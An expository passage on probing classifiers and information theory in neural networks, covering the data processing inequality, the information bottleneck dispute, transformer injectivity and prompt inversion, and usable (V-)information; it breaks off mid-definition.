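# Information in the intermediate layers of neural networks, and why information that is present may not be usable

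## Layers, mutual information and the data processing inequality

An artificial neural network is a function built from a stack of simpler functions, called layers. The first layer takes the input, such as an image or a sentence encoded as numbers, each later layer takes the output of the layer below, and the last layer produces the network's output. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers that the intermediate layers produce. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to find out what information those numbers contain by training small classifiers, called probes, on them. A probe is trained to predict, from the numbers at one layer, a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true, or a property of the network's later behaviour. When the probe predicts well, people tend to say that the layer contains the property.

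Probes often do best in the middle layers. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found a peak in the middle layers when they probed a speech model for the word in a short clip, but no such peak for phonemes. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) probed a robot's control model for how far the robot had got with its task. The probe scored zero in the earliest layers, and its score held steady through the middle and deep layers and dropped at the last. In contrast, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mid-depth layers did poorly on meaning.

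According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, computing on data cannot increase the information the data carry about anything else. Each layer is computed from the layer below, so information about a label can only stay level or fall from one layer to the next. A middle layer may therefore hold more information than the last, which is consistent with the drop at the end of these curves. The climb before it is harder to explain, because a probe does much better on the tenth layer than on the first, even though the tenth holds no more information about the label. Choi and colleagues write that such a curve "seemingly violates" the inequality. Explaining why the violation is only apparent requires exact definitions of what a layer is, what a probe measures and what the theorem covers.

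### From input to emitted token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every token position. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each update has two parts. An attention block adds to the vector a weighted sum of information from the hidden states at this position and earlier ones. A feed-forward block then processes each position separately and adds its own result. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both parts in detail. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200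 hidden states, not counting the initial vectors.

After the last layer, a matrix called the output map turns the final hidden state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model then either samples a token from these probabilities or picks the most likely one, appends this token to the input, and repeats the computation.

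Only the logits at the last position determine the next token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* points out that this is also the only position that can attend to the entire input. Any information in a long prompt that affects the next token must therefore be in a single vector, the one at the last position, by the final layer.

### Training and scoring a probe

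The word "probe" in this sense comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio freeze a network, run labelled inputs through it, record the hidden states $h$ at one layer, and train the classifier $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$ to predict the labels from $h$. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the entries of $h$ plus a constant for each class, then converts these sums into probabilities. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, so the probe does not change the network.

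The procedure has changed little in ten years. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) averages the hidden states over all tokens, fits a linear probe at every layer on a training split, scores it on a separate test split, and records the depth at which accuracy peaks. The test split matters because a probe with enough free parameters can memorise its training examples.

Researchers most often score probes by accuracy. For numerical targets they use $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for. For yes/no labels many prefer the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe can have a perfect AUC even if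 the probabilities it assigns are very inaccurate.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Researchers therefore compare a probe's score with the score from always guessing the most common label, or from probing a copy of the network with random weights. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It used a probe on the hidden states of a 70-billion-parameter model to predict whether a prompt would derail the response, and accuracy (averaged over the two classes) peaked at 0.866. From layer 16 on, the probe beat all 200 reruns with shuffled labels, which ruled out luck. But a probe on a small model that had never produced such responses reached 0.72, which showed that much of the score came from the prompts themselves. Presumably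 the derailing prompts were more ambiguous, and the hidden states of any competent model reflect that.

### Entropy and mutual information

"Information" in the theorem is Shannon's quantity, which starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a label $Y$ is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads 0. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains on average after one has seen another variable $Z$, here a hidden state. (The letter $H$ is taken, so $Z$ will stand for hidden states from here on.) Mutual information is the difference:

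$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid Z).$$

Mutual information is never negative, is zero when the two variables are independent, and cannot exceed $H(Y)$. Because of this upper bound, it stays finite when the label has finitely many values, however many decimals the hidden state has. Between two continuous variables it can be infinite, which is one reason Armano (2025) treats all variables as discrete in *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons*.

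Two features of the definition cause most of the later confusion. First, mutual information is a property of a pair of random variables, so it describes a population of inputs and not a single vector. The same layer can hold 0.9 bits about a label on one data set and 0.2 on another. Second, mutual information doesn't depend on format. A one-to-one function of $Z$ has the same mutual information with another variable as $Z$ does, a basic property listed in the notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, so scrambling a hidden state by a reversible rule loses no information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information about whether a lion is present, but only the picture would help a person recognize one.

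### The inequality and its proof

Let $Z_1$ be the state of one layer and $Z_2$ that of the next. The network computes $Z_2$ from $Z_1$ alone, so for anyone who already has $Z_1$, seeing $Z_2$ adds nothing about the label. Variables in this relation form a Markov chain, $Y \to Z_1 \to Z_2$, and for any such chain the data processing inequality holds:

$$I(Y;Z_2) \le I(Y;Z_1).$$

The proof needs only the chain rule for mutual information, which Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, derives from the corresponding rule for entropy. By the chain rule, the information that two variables carry together is what the first carries plus what the second adds for someone who has the first. One may take the two layers in either order:

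$$I(Y;Z_1,Z_2) = I(Y;Z_1) + I(Y;Z_2\mid Z_1) = I(Y;Z_2) + I(Y;Z_1\mid Z_2).$$

The term $I(Y;Z_2\mid Z_1)$ is zero, because $Z_2$ adds nothing once $Z_1$ is known. Hence

$$I(Y;Z_1) = I(Y;Z_2) + I(Y;Z_1\mid Z_2),$$

and since the last term cannot be negative, the inequality follows. That term is also the exact size of the loss: it is what the lower layer could still tell someone who had the upper one. Where it is zero, the step has discarded nothing that bears on $Y$, and $Z_2$ is what statisticians call a sufficient statistic.

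Repeating the argument for each layer gives the chain $I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;Z_1) \ge I(Y;Z_2) \ge \dots$, where $X$ is the input. Alain and Bengio state the same result in terms of conditional entropy, which can never fall with depth, and note that it still holds when the layers include randomness, such as the dropout that some networks use in training. Armano separates the uncertainty about the label at a given layer into two parts. One is $H(Y\mid X)$, the uncertainty that remains even when the input is known, and the other is the uncertainty added by information lost in the layers so far. Later layers can't reduce either part.

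By the same reasoning, no function of the input can predict a target better than the full input allows, so the best $R^2$ achievable from the full input is a ceiling on a probe's score. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) applies this ceiling to small transformers trained to estimate an overall effect from several noisy studies. Garg probed their hidden states for the logarithm of the studies' total precision. On data of an unfamiliar kind, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 because the data were less informative. The $R^2$ available from the reported variances alone, which Garg used as a floor, rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the hidden states captured about the same share of what was available. Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly in this toy setting.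 For a real language model it has to be estimated, and an estimate that is too low makes the probe's score look better than it is.

### What a probe's loss reveals

A probe does not compute mutual information. It can, however, put a floor under it. Suppose a probe sees $Z$ and assigns probability $q(y\mid Z)$ to each label. Its log loss, the quantity that training minimises, is the average of $-\log_2 q(Y\mid Z)$ at the true label. If $p$ denotes the true probabilities, the loss splits into two parts:

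$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Y\mid Z)\right] = H(Y\mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid Z)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid Z)\big)\right].$$

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the penalty in bits for predicting with $q$ when the truth is $p$. It is never negative, so the loss is never below $H(Y\mid Z)$, and therefore

$$I(Y;Z) \ge H(Y) - \text{log loss}.$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used this bound in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* to measure how much information about grammar the language model BERT holds. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits in their data, and the best probe on BERT's vectors had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the vectors carry at least about 3.38 bits about the tag. The figure is approximate because the bound holds for the average over the whole population, and a researcher has only a finite test set,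 on which a probe can do better by chance.

Probes give only lower bounds on information, so they can rank two representations in the wrong order. FastText vectors depend on the word alone and ignore the sentence around it. If no two BERT vectors coincide, which is a mild assumption, a BERT vector determines its word and therefore the fastText vector too. By the data processing inequality, it then holds at least as much information as the fastText vector. Yet on Turkish, the probe on BERT's vectors had a loss of 0.36 bits, while the probe on fastText vectors had a loss of only 0.23, which would suggest that fastText holds more. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this reversal to training on finite data, which left the lower bound for BERT looser than the one for fastText.

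An experiment by Alain and Bengio on an untrained network shows how far a linear probe can underestimate the information in a layer. They drew inputs of 128 random numbers, gave each a label that a linear classifier can read off perfectly, and passed the inputs through 32 layers of 128 units with random weights. The probe's error rate was essentially zero on the raw input and rose towards 50%, the rate for random guessing, in the deepest layers. Yet the layers lose no Shannon information, because each is a one-to-one function of the input. A random square matrix is invertible with probability one, and so is the activation function they chose, which halves negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. In exact arithmetic, the mutual information with the label therefore stays at 1 bit in every layer. So although a high probe score is evidence that information is present, a low score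 is compatible with any amount of it unless there is some further argument about the probe.

Accuracy also gives a bound through Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani proves in the same notes. For two equally likely labels and an error rate $e$, mutual information is at least $1 - H_2(e)$, where $H_2(e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. So if a probe is right 90% of the time, the mutual information is at least about 0.53 bits. This bound is usually looser than the one from log loss, since accuracy doesn't reflect how confident each prediction was. The two scores can also disagree about which reader is better. When Choi and colleagues retrained the upper layers of their speech model as part of the reader, the retrained version had better log loss throughout, but a plain linear probe was slightly more accurate in the early layers.

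### Three layers with known values

In a small enough network, we can calculate the true values by hand and see the probe's problem. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent fair bits, and let the label $Y$ be $A$ XOR $B$, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they agree. The label is also a fair bit, so $H(Y) = 1$.

| Layer | Hidden state | $H(Y\mid Z)$ | $I(Y;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(A, B)$ | 0 | 1 bit |
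| 2 | $(A, B, A \text{ XOR } B)$ | 0 | 1 bit |
| 3 | $A$ AND $B$ | 0.69 | 0.31 bits |

The values in layer 1 determine the label, leaving no uncertainty about it. Layer 2 has an extra coordinate equal to the label, but its mutual information with the label is the same as layer 1's. The extra coordinate adds no information because it is a function of the other two, and no information is lost because the step from layer 1 to layer 2 is one-to-one.

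Layer 3 keeps a single bit, which is 1 only when $A$ and $B$ are both 1. That happens a quarter of the time, and then the label is certainly 0. In the remaining three quarters the pair is 00, 01 or 10 with equal chances, so the label is 1 with probability 2/3, and the uncertainty left is $H_2(1/3) \approx 0.918$ bits. On average that makes $0.75 \times 0.918 \approx 0.689$, and the mutual information is $1 - 0.689 \approx 0.311$ bits. The best possible guess from layer 3 is right 75% of the time. No probe can improve on that, however large, and neither can any further layer. (Fano's inequality, applied to 75%, would have guaranteed only 0.19 of the 0.31 bits.)

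The Shannon values are 1, 1 and 0.31, which never increase, as the theorem requires. Layer 2 is still the obvious place to put a simple probe. To express that preference, we need a different quantity, usable information, which measures how much a limited reader can extract.

### Token positions

The data processing inequality requires each state to depend on the label only through the state before it. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) writes the transformer as a recurrence, $r_{i+1} = r_i + L_{i+1}(r_i)$, where $r_i$ stands for the hidden states at all positions. Taken together, these states meet the requirement, so their information about any label can only fall or stay the same from one layer to the next. The inequality does not apply to the hidden state at a single position, because attention brings in information from other positions.

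The two bits from the example show how large the effect can be. Suppose the prompt has two tokens, the first encoding $A$ and the second $B$. Before any attention, the second position holds only $B$, which is independent of the label $A$ XOR $B$, so it has 0 bits of information about the label. After one attention step copies $A$ to the second position, that position has 1 bit. The two positions together have 1 bit both before and after this step. Tulsiani uses the same three variables to show that two variables can be independent but carry a full bit of information about each other when the third is known.

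Real models show curves of this shape. *How Much is Left?* (2026) used a linear probe to predict from a hidden state how many more tokens the model Qwen3-4B would write in answering a school mathematics problem. The probe did badly on the initial vector, which reflects little beyond the current token. It improved through the middle of the network and levelled off in the upper third, at an average error of around 80 tokens. Part of this improvement may come from information becoming easier for a linear probe to read. But a single token gives hardly any clue to the remaining length, so most of the improvement very likely comes from information from other positions.

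The data processing inequality still does not apply when vectors are averaged over positions, as is common in probing. The average at one layer is not a function of the average at the layer below, because two sets of vectors with the same mean can produce sets with different means one layer up. Choi and colleagues averaged their speech model's vectors over time before probing, so some of the rise towards their mid-depth peak could in principle be a real increase in information. They attribute the rise to the limits of the linear probe, and the curve flattened when they used stronger probes, which supports their explanation.

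Skip connections raise the same problem. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a link from the input to layer 64. Early in training, their probes performed worse with depth until layer 64, where they recovered. Layer 64 can hold more information than layer 63 without violating the data processing inequality, because it also receives the input directly. In a transformer, by contrast, each block adds its result to the hidden state it receives, so the full set of hidden states across positions is still the only path to later layers.

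The data processing inequality applies when comparing the hidden states at all positions of a layer with the final hidden state at the last position. That final hidden state is a function of the hidden states at all positions of any earlier layer, the logits are a function of the final hidden state, and the emitted token depends only on the logits and possibly a random draw. The token therefore cannot carry more information about a label than the logits do, the logits cannot carry more than the final hidden state, and the final hidden state cannot carry more than all the positions of any earlier layer taken together.

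## The view that information is what an ideal reader could recover

On one view, a layer contains a property to the extent that an ideal reader, with unlimited data and computing power, could predict the property from the hidden state. Mutual information measures this. Its main attraction is that it doesn't depend on researchers' choices. Different probes trained on the same layer get different scores, but the layer's mutual information with the label is a single value, which doesn't change when the hidden states are rotated or rescaled.

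The choice of probe can change the answer, as happened with ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context. Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared ELMo's second layer with its initial, context-free word vectors on part-of-speech tagging. The two differed under a linear probe, but a small neural network did no better on the second layer than on the word vectors. Hewitt and Liang preferred simple probes, because a complex one might learn the task instead of revealing what the vectors encode. Pimentel and colleagues call this choice between learning the task and revealing the encoding a false dichotomy. A probe's only input is the vector, so however much it learns, it cannot tag words better on average than the information in the vector allows. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, since the lowest log loss gives the tightest lower bound on mutual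 information. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks with randomly chosen settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. They argue that the linear probe's result on ELMo suggests only that the second layer makes the information more accessible.

### The information bottleneck

If mutual information measures what a layer contains, tracking it during training should reveal what the network learns to keep. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) built a theory of deep learning on this idea. They used an objective that Tishby and colleagues had introduced in 2000 under the name information bottleneck. A good representation $Z$ of an input $X$, for predicting a label $Y$, minimises

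$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z).$$

The first term is what the representation retains about the input, and the second is what it retains about the label. The number $\beta$ sets how many extra bits about the input are acceptable in exchange for one more bit about the label. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) explains that a $\beta$ near zero favours mapping every input to the same point, while a very large $\beta$ favours keeping everything relevant to the label, however many bits about the input that takes. For example, if the inputs are photographs of handwritten digits, with all ten digits equally common, a representation that keeps only the identity of the digit has $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits about the photograph and the same 3.3 bits about the label. A perfect copy of the photograph also has those 3.3 bits about the label, plus many more about the slant and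 thickness of the strokes.

The information plane plots $I(X;Z)$ on the horizontal axis and $I(Y;Z)$ on the vertical. Each layer is a point at each moment of training, and by the data processing inequality no point lies above the diagonal. Tishby and Zaslavsky predicted two phases of training. In the fitting phase, the points move up as the layers gain information about the label. In the compression phase, they move left as the layers lose information about the input that is irrelevant to the label. According to the theory, this compression is what makes networks generalise to new data.

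Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported both phases in a small network. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) reran it for *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* and report that it sorts inputs of 12 numbers into two classes, using layers of 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Its activation function is tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated mutual information by dividing each unit's range into bins and recording which bin the unit's output fell into for each input.

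### The dispute over compression

Saxe and colleagues (2018) attributed the compression phase to the activation function. As the weights grow, tanh pushes more values towards −1 or 1, so they pile up in the outermost bins. ReLU, a popular alternative that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, has no such upper limit, and they found no compression with it. If they are right, networks can learn well without the compression phase that had been proposed to explain their success.

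Goldfeld and colleagues went further and argued that compression of the true mutual information is impossible in the original network. The network adds no randomness, so its hidden states are a fixed function of the input, and since tanh is strictly increasing, almost every choice of weights sends different inputs to different states. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used $2^{12} = 4096$ equally likely inputs. The mutual information between input and hidden state is therefore 12 bits in every hidden layer throughout training, even in the layer with three units, because three real numbers are enough to give each of the 4,096 inputs a distinct state. If the inputs had come from a continuous distribution, the mutual information would have been infinite.

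The falling curves must then come from the bins. In a network without randomness, the mutual information between the input and the binned state equals the entropy of the binned state, which depends on how widely the inputs spread over the bins. The entropy is 12 bits if each of the 4,096 inputs has its own bin, but only 1 bit if they are split evenly between two bins, even though a reader who measured the state more precisely could still tell all 4,096 apart. When Goldfeld and colleagues shrank the bins, the curves settled at the full 12 bits. They concluded that earlier studies had measured clustering, the tendency of hidden states from the same class to gather.

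Adding a little Gaussian noise to every hidden unit makes mutual information meaningful, because states that lie very close together become indistinguishable. Small amounts of noise did not hurt accuracy on handwritten digits. Networks made about 50 validation errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05, but about 2,200 when the standard deviation was 0.5. In a simple example, a single noisy tanh unit receives four inputs, with −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. At first all four outputs coincide. As the weight grows, they spread apart, and then tanh pushes the first three together near −1. If the inputs are equally likely, a reader who can separate all four has 2 bits of information about the input, while a reader who can only tell the classes apart has 0.81 bits.

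The noisy version of the original network compressed as its hidden states formed clusters. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights to prevent saturation, compression almost vanished, but test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the unconstrained network. In the unconstrained network, the test loss began to rise while two of the layers were compressing. Goldfeld and colleagues suggest that compression and generalisation may not be causally related, though a one-point difference in a tiny network is weak evidence either way. Their results also count against Saxe and colleagues, because a linear version of the network, which cannot saturate, also compressed when its layers squeezed the data into fewer dimensions.

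Defenders of the theory replied to the objection about activation functions. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that activity in a ReLU network has no fixed range, so fixed-width bins work poorly for some layers and points in training. Its estimator sets the bins according to the observed activity, and with these bins ReLU networks show compression that fixed bins underestimate. This is a fair answer to Saxe and colleagues but not to Goldfeld and colleagues, because binned entropy still measures clustering regardless of where the bin edges are.

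Adding noise is a better way to save the theory. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) argues that slightly noisy networks can stand in for ordinary ones because they perform similarly and learn closely related representations. But the information in their layers is hard to estimate. For one of their plots, Goldfeld and colleagues calculated that guaranteeing an error within 10% would take 4 billion samples, so they used 4 million after checking that the estimate was stable. The number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of units, and a language model's hidden state has thousands of units, compared with at most ten in their layers.

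### The sentence as a ceiling

Pimentel and colleagues ran into the same degeneracy from the side of language. If no two BERT vectors coincide, as they assume, the sentence $S$ is recoverable from its vectors, which gives, for any grammatical label $Y$,

$$I(Y;S) \ge I(Y;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I\big(Y;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(Y;S).$$

Both inequalities follow from the data processing inequality, and since the two ends are equal, so is everything between them. BERT's vectors therefore hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Under the same assumption, even a single word's vector determines the whole sentence. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about BERT, only how far context helps to determine a word's grammatical role, which is a fact about the language.

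Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect ones. FastText's vectors appeared to hold more information than BERT's in other languages besides Turkish. For parts of speech, the estimates favoured BERT in only five of eleven languages, and by less than 9%. For dependency labels, which describe how a word relates to the word it depends on, for instance as its subject or object, BERT came out ahead in all eleven languages, but by 12% at most. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers need a formal account of how easily a probe can extract information, and left it to others to develop one.

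The weak point in this argument is the assumption that no two sentences have the same vector. Pimentel and colleagues argue that such a coincidence would be extremely unlikely, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. That reasoning works for vectors drawn at random, but BERT's vectors come from training, which might in principle give two sentences the same vector.

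### Injectivity of language models

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, replace the assumption with a theorem for decoder-only transformers, in which, unlike in BERT, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. They prove that, with probability one, the map from prompts to final hidden states at the last token is injective, meaning that any two different prompts within the context length give different states.

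The proof treats the network's weights as variables. For any two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their final hidden states is a function of the weights. This function is built from smooth operations such as sums, products and exponentials, and it is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. A nonzero polynomial in two variables, for example, can vanish along a curve but not over a whole area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different final states, for example with an attention head that attends to the first token where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability one. Because the number of prompts within the context length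 is finite, the same is true of all pairs at once.

After any finite number of gradient descent steps, the weights still avoid the exceptional set with probability one. Each step is itself a real-analytic map, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that, for step sizes between 0 and 1, it cannot carry a region of positive volume onto a set of volume zero.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to the last-token state at every layer. For each layer, either some pair of prompts produces the same state whatever the weights are, or almost no choice of weights gives any two prompts the same state. He notes that the guarantee does not cover clipping of gradients or weights, or updates in low-precision arithmetic. Developers of large models routinely use both, so the theorem describes an idealised training run.

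A transformer loses no information about its prompt, even though some of its parts lose information about their inputs. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales its input, so it maps a vector and its double to nearly the same output. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that a transformer is invertible on token sequences, the only inputs a language model receives, though not on arbitrary vectors. Normalisation would cause a collision only if two prompts produced vectors that were multiples of each other when they reached it.

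For real models, the evidence is empirical. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, compared last-token states across about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions at any layer of any model. The threshold for a collision was a distance of one millionth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. They then extended each of the ten prompts with the closest states by every token in the vocabulary, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

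They also recovered prompts from hidden states. The state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so their algorithm, SIPIT, can recover the tokens in order. It feeds the model candidates for the first token until one reproduces the observed state, then keeps that token and repeats the process for each later position. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

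SIPIT needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of a layer. The theorem concerns only the last position's hidden state, and Nikolaou and colleagues know of no efficient way to recover the prompt from that state alone. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, SIPIT has to check at most a million candidates for a 20-token prompt, while a blind search using only the last state would cover about $10^{94}$ prompts. The last state identifies the prompt uniquely, as a cryptographic hash does for all practical purposes, but nobody can work out a prompt from its hash alone.

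### Finite precision

Computers store hidden states with a limited number of digits, so different states can round to the same one, which is called a collision. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits and found no collisions, and SIPIT still recovered 10-token prompts without error from the 4-bit models. Rounding the states themselves is a harder test, because rounding the weights only produces a different network, whose hidden states can still differ by tiny amounts. Von Strauss proves that no collision can occur as long as rounding moves each state by less than half the smallest distance between any two states. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, he found no collisions when states were rounded to 8 bits per number, but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, concentrated in the deeper layers. His method uses one step size for a whole layer, set by its largest value,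 so a few outliers make the rounding coarse for every other number. A better rounding method would probably produce fewer collisions.

Even at ordinary numerical precision, some different prompts may produce states too close to tell apart. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compare a sequence with the same sequence whose last token is repeated once more. They prove that, if the effect of a token's position fades with distance, the last token's final-layer states in the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. In Gemma 7B, with sequences of ones, the difference neared machine precision at around 50 tokens. They also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero, and it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. They did not inspect Gemini's hidden states, so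 collapsing states are only an inferred cause of those errors.

The theorem and the collapse are compatible because distances can shrink towards zero without reaching it. In finite precision, though, a small enough distance rounds to zero. Collision tests on web text and code are weak evidence about this risk because such text rarely contains hundreds of identical tokens in a row.

Because hidden states are stored at finite precision, the map from prompts to last-token states can be injective only up to a certain prompt length. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most $2^{65536}$ values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or about 17 bits per token, so at about 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states, and some prompts must share a state. Nearly all of these possible prompts are gibberish. Real text is far more predictable,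 so the limit for real text is much higher.

### Why the measure ranks no layer above another

Setting precision aside, suppose the hidden state $Z$ determines the prompt $X$. Then the data processing inequality applies in both directions, and for any label $Y$

$$I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the layer or the weights. Since the injectivity theorem covers random initial weights, the equation also holds for an untrained model. The last-token state in an early layer of a random transformer therefore has as much Shannon information about whether a statement is true as the best layer of the best trained model.

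If a prompt contains the product of two very large primes, the hidden states at every layer contain full information about the primes in Shannon's sense, because the product determines them. But no known method could extract the primes in a reasonable time, so the claim that the hidden states contain the answer is true but useless.

The result also means that a probe can improve in later layers even if they add no information about the prompt. In exact arithmetic, the first round of attention can already give the last position everything about the prompt. Attention can explain the early gains of the probe that predicted how many tokens Qwen3-4B would still write, but the later gains must come from a change in the information's form. For example, differences that were too small for the probe to detect may have grown large enough to detect.

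Nikolaou and colleagues draw the more favourable conclusion that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason, which is useful to anyone diagnosing the failure. They also argue, as a legal matter, that a company that stores hidden states is in effect storing its users' text and should protect it accordingly. The ideal reader's measure does show a large loss of information between the hidden state and the emitted token, since a single token from Llama's vocabulary carries at most 17 bits. But it cannot rank the layers, because it finds no difference in information between them.

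### What compression studies still measure

Later work on compression uses quantities that do vary. Conklin and colleagues estimate entropy in language models with soft bins. They scale each hidden state to length one and spread its weight over a set of random directions, giving more weight to the closer ones. Averaging these weights over many states gives a distribution whose entropy is high when the states point in many different directions. To estimate $I(X;Z)$, they subtract the average entropy among states that share the same recent tokens. To estimate $I(Y;Z)$, they do the same with states grouped by the tokens that follow.

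The estimates show the two phases of the bottleneck theory during the training of OLMo2 7B, an open language model. Information about the coming text rises first, and then information about the input slowly falls. Smaller models compressed poorly late in training. The ratio of $I(Y;Z)$ to $I(X;Z)$, which Conklin and colleagues call optimality, correlates with performance on six benchmarks across six families of models. In a separate comparison of 47 models, the information in the hidden states about which texts people prefer correlated with performance at $r = 0.76$, which accounts for a little over half of the variance.

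Conklin and colleagues describe training as forgetting. If the models are injective, the exact value of $I(X;Z)$ does not change, so nothing is forgotten in Shannon's sense. Instead, a reader who sees $Z$ imprecisely can tell fewer inputs apart, which is the same clustering that Goldfeld and colleagues identified in small networks. This is still worth measuring, and the correlations suggest that it matters for performance, though they cannot show that compression improves performance. The ratio compares models with the diagonal of the information plane, but as Conklin and colleagues note, the true limit can lie below the diagonal, so an optimally compressed model may score less than 1.

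Von Strauss measures how far apart the hidden states of the most similar prompts lie, relative to the states' average length, and how far a state moves for each token that differs. The relative distances are fairly stable across depth and larger in Llama models than in Qwen models. Movement per token shrinks as prompts get longer. In a small GPT-2 that he trained from scratch, neither quantity drifted during training. This is compatible with the compression in OLMo2, because he looked at the pairs that are hardest to tell apart in a much smaller model, while Conklin and colleagues averaged over all states.

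All the estimates that show compression depend on a chosen resolution, set by the width of a bin, the amount of noise, or how sharply the soft bins divide the space. Choosing a resolution restricts the reader, which using Shannon information was meant to avoid. Limiting resolution is also an odd restriction to choose, because linear probes often fail because of how the information is arranged. For example, a linear probe can fail to recover the XOR of two bits even when each bit is easy to read.

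## The view that information is what a limited reader can extract

Shannon's measure ignores the format of information, but a network's layers mostly change that format. Alain and Bengio pointed this out when they introduced probes. A classification network ends in a linear classifier, and in their view the earlier layers rearrange the data until a linear classifier can handle them. They therefore proposed defining the "information" in a layer as how well a linear classifier can predict the label from it. By this definition, a later layer can have more information than an earlier one. In a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the probe's error rate fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. After the network was trained, the error rate fell at nearly every layer.

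Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) developed this idea into a general measure, predictive V-information, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The measure works for any restricted class of readers, such as linear classifiers.

### Usable information defined

A reader is a function that takes a hidden state, or a blank $\varnothing$ when no hidden state is given, and returns a probability for each label. Let $f[z](y)$ be the probability that reader $f$ assigns to label $y$ given $z$. A predictive family $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of such readers, for example all linear probes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wz+b)$.

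The family must satisfy one condition, called optional ignorance. If any reader in the family ever outputs a distribution $P$, the family must also contain a reader that outputs $P$ for every input, including the blank. Linear probes meet this condition because a probe with $W$ set to zero returns the same probabilities, determined by $b$, for every input. Without the constant $b$, they would not meet it. A probe without $b$ gives even odds for an all-zero hidden state even if 90% of the labels are "yes", so it could do worse than a reader that receives only the blank and outputs the frequency of each label.

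The V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that readers in the family can reach or approach, with or without the hidden state:

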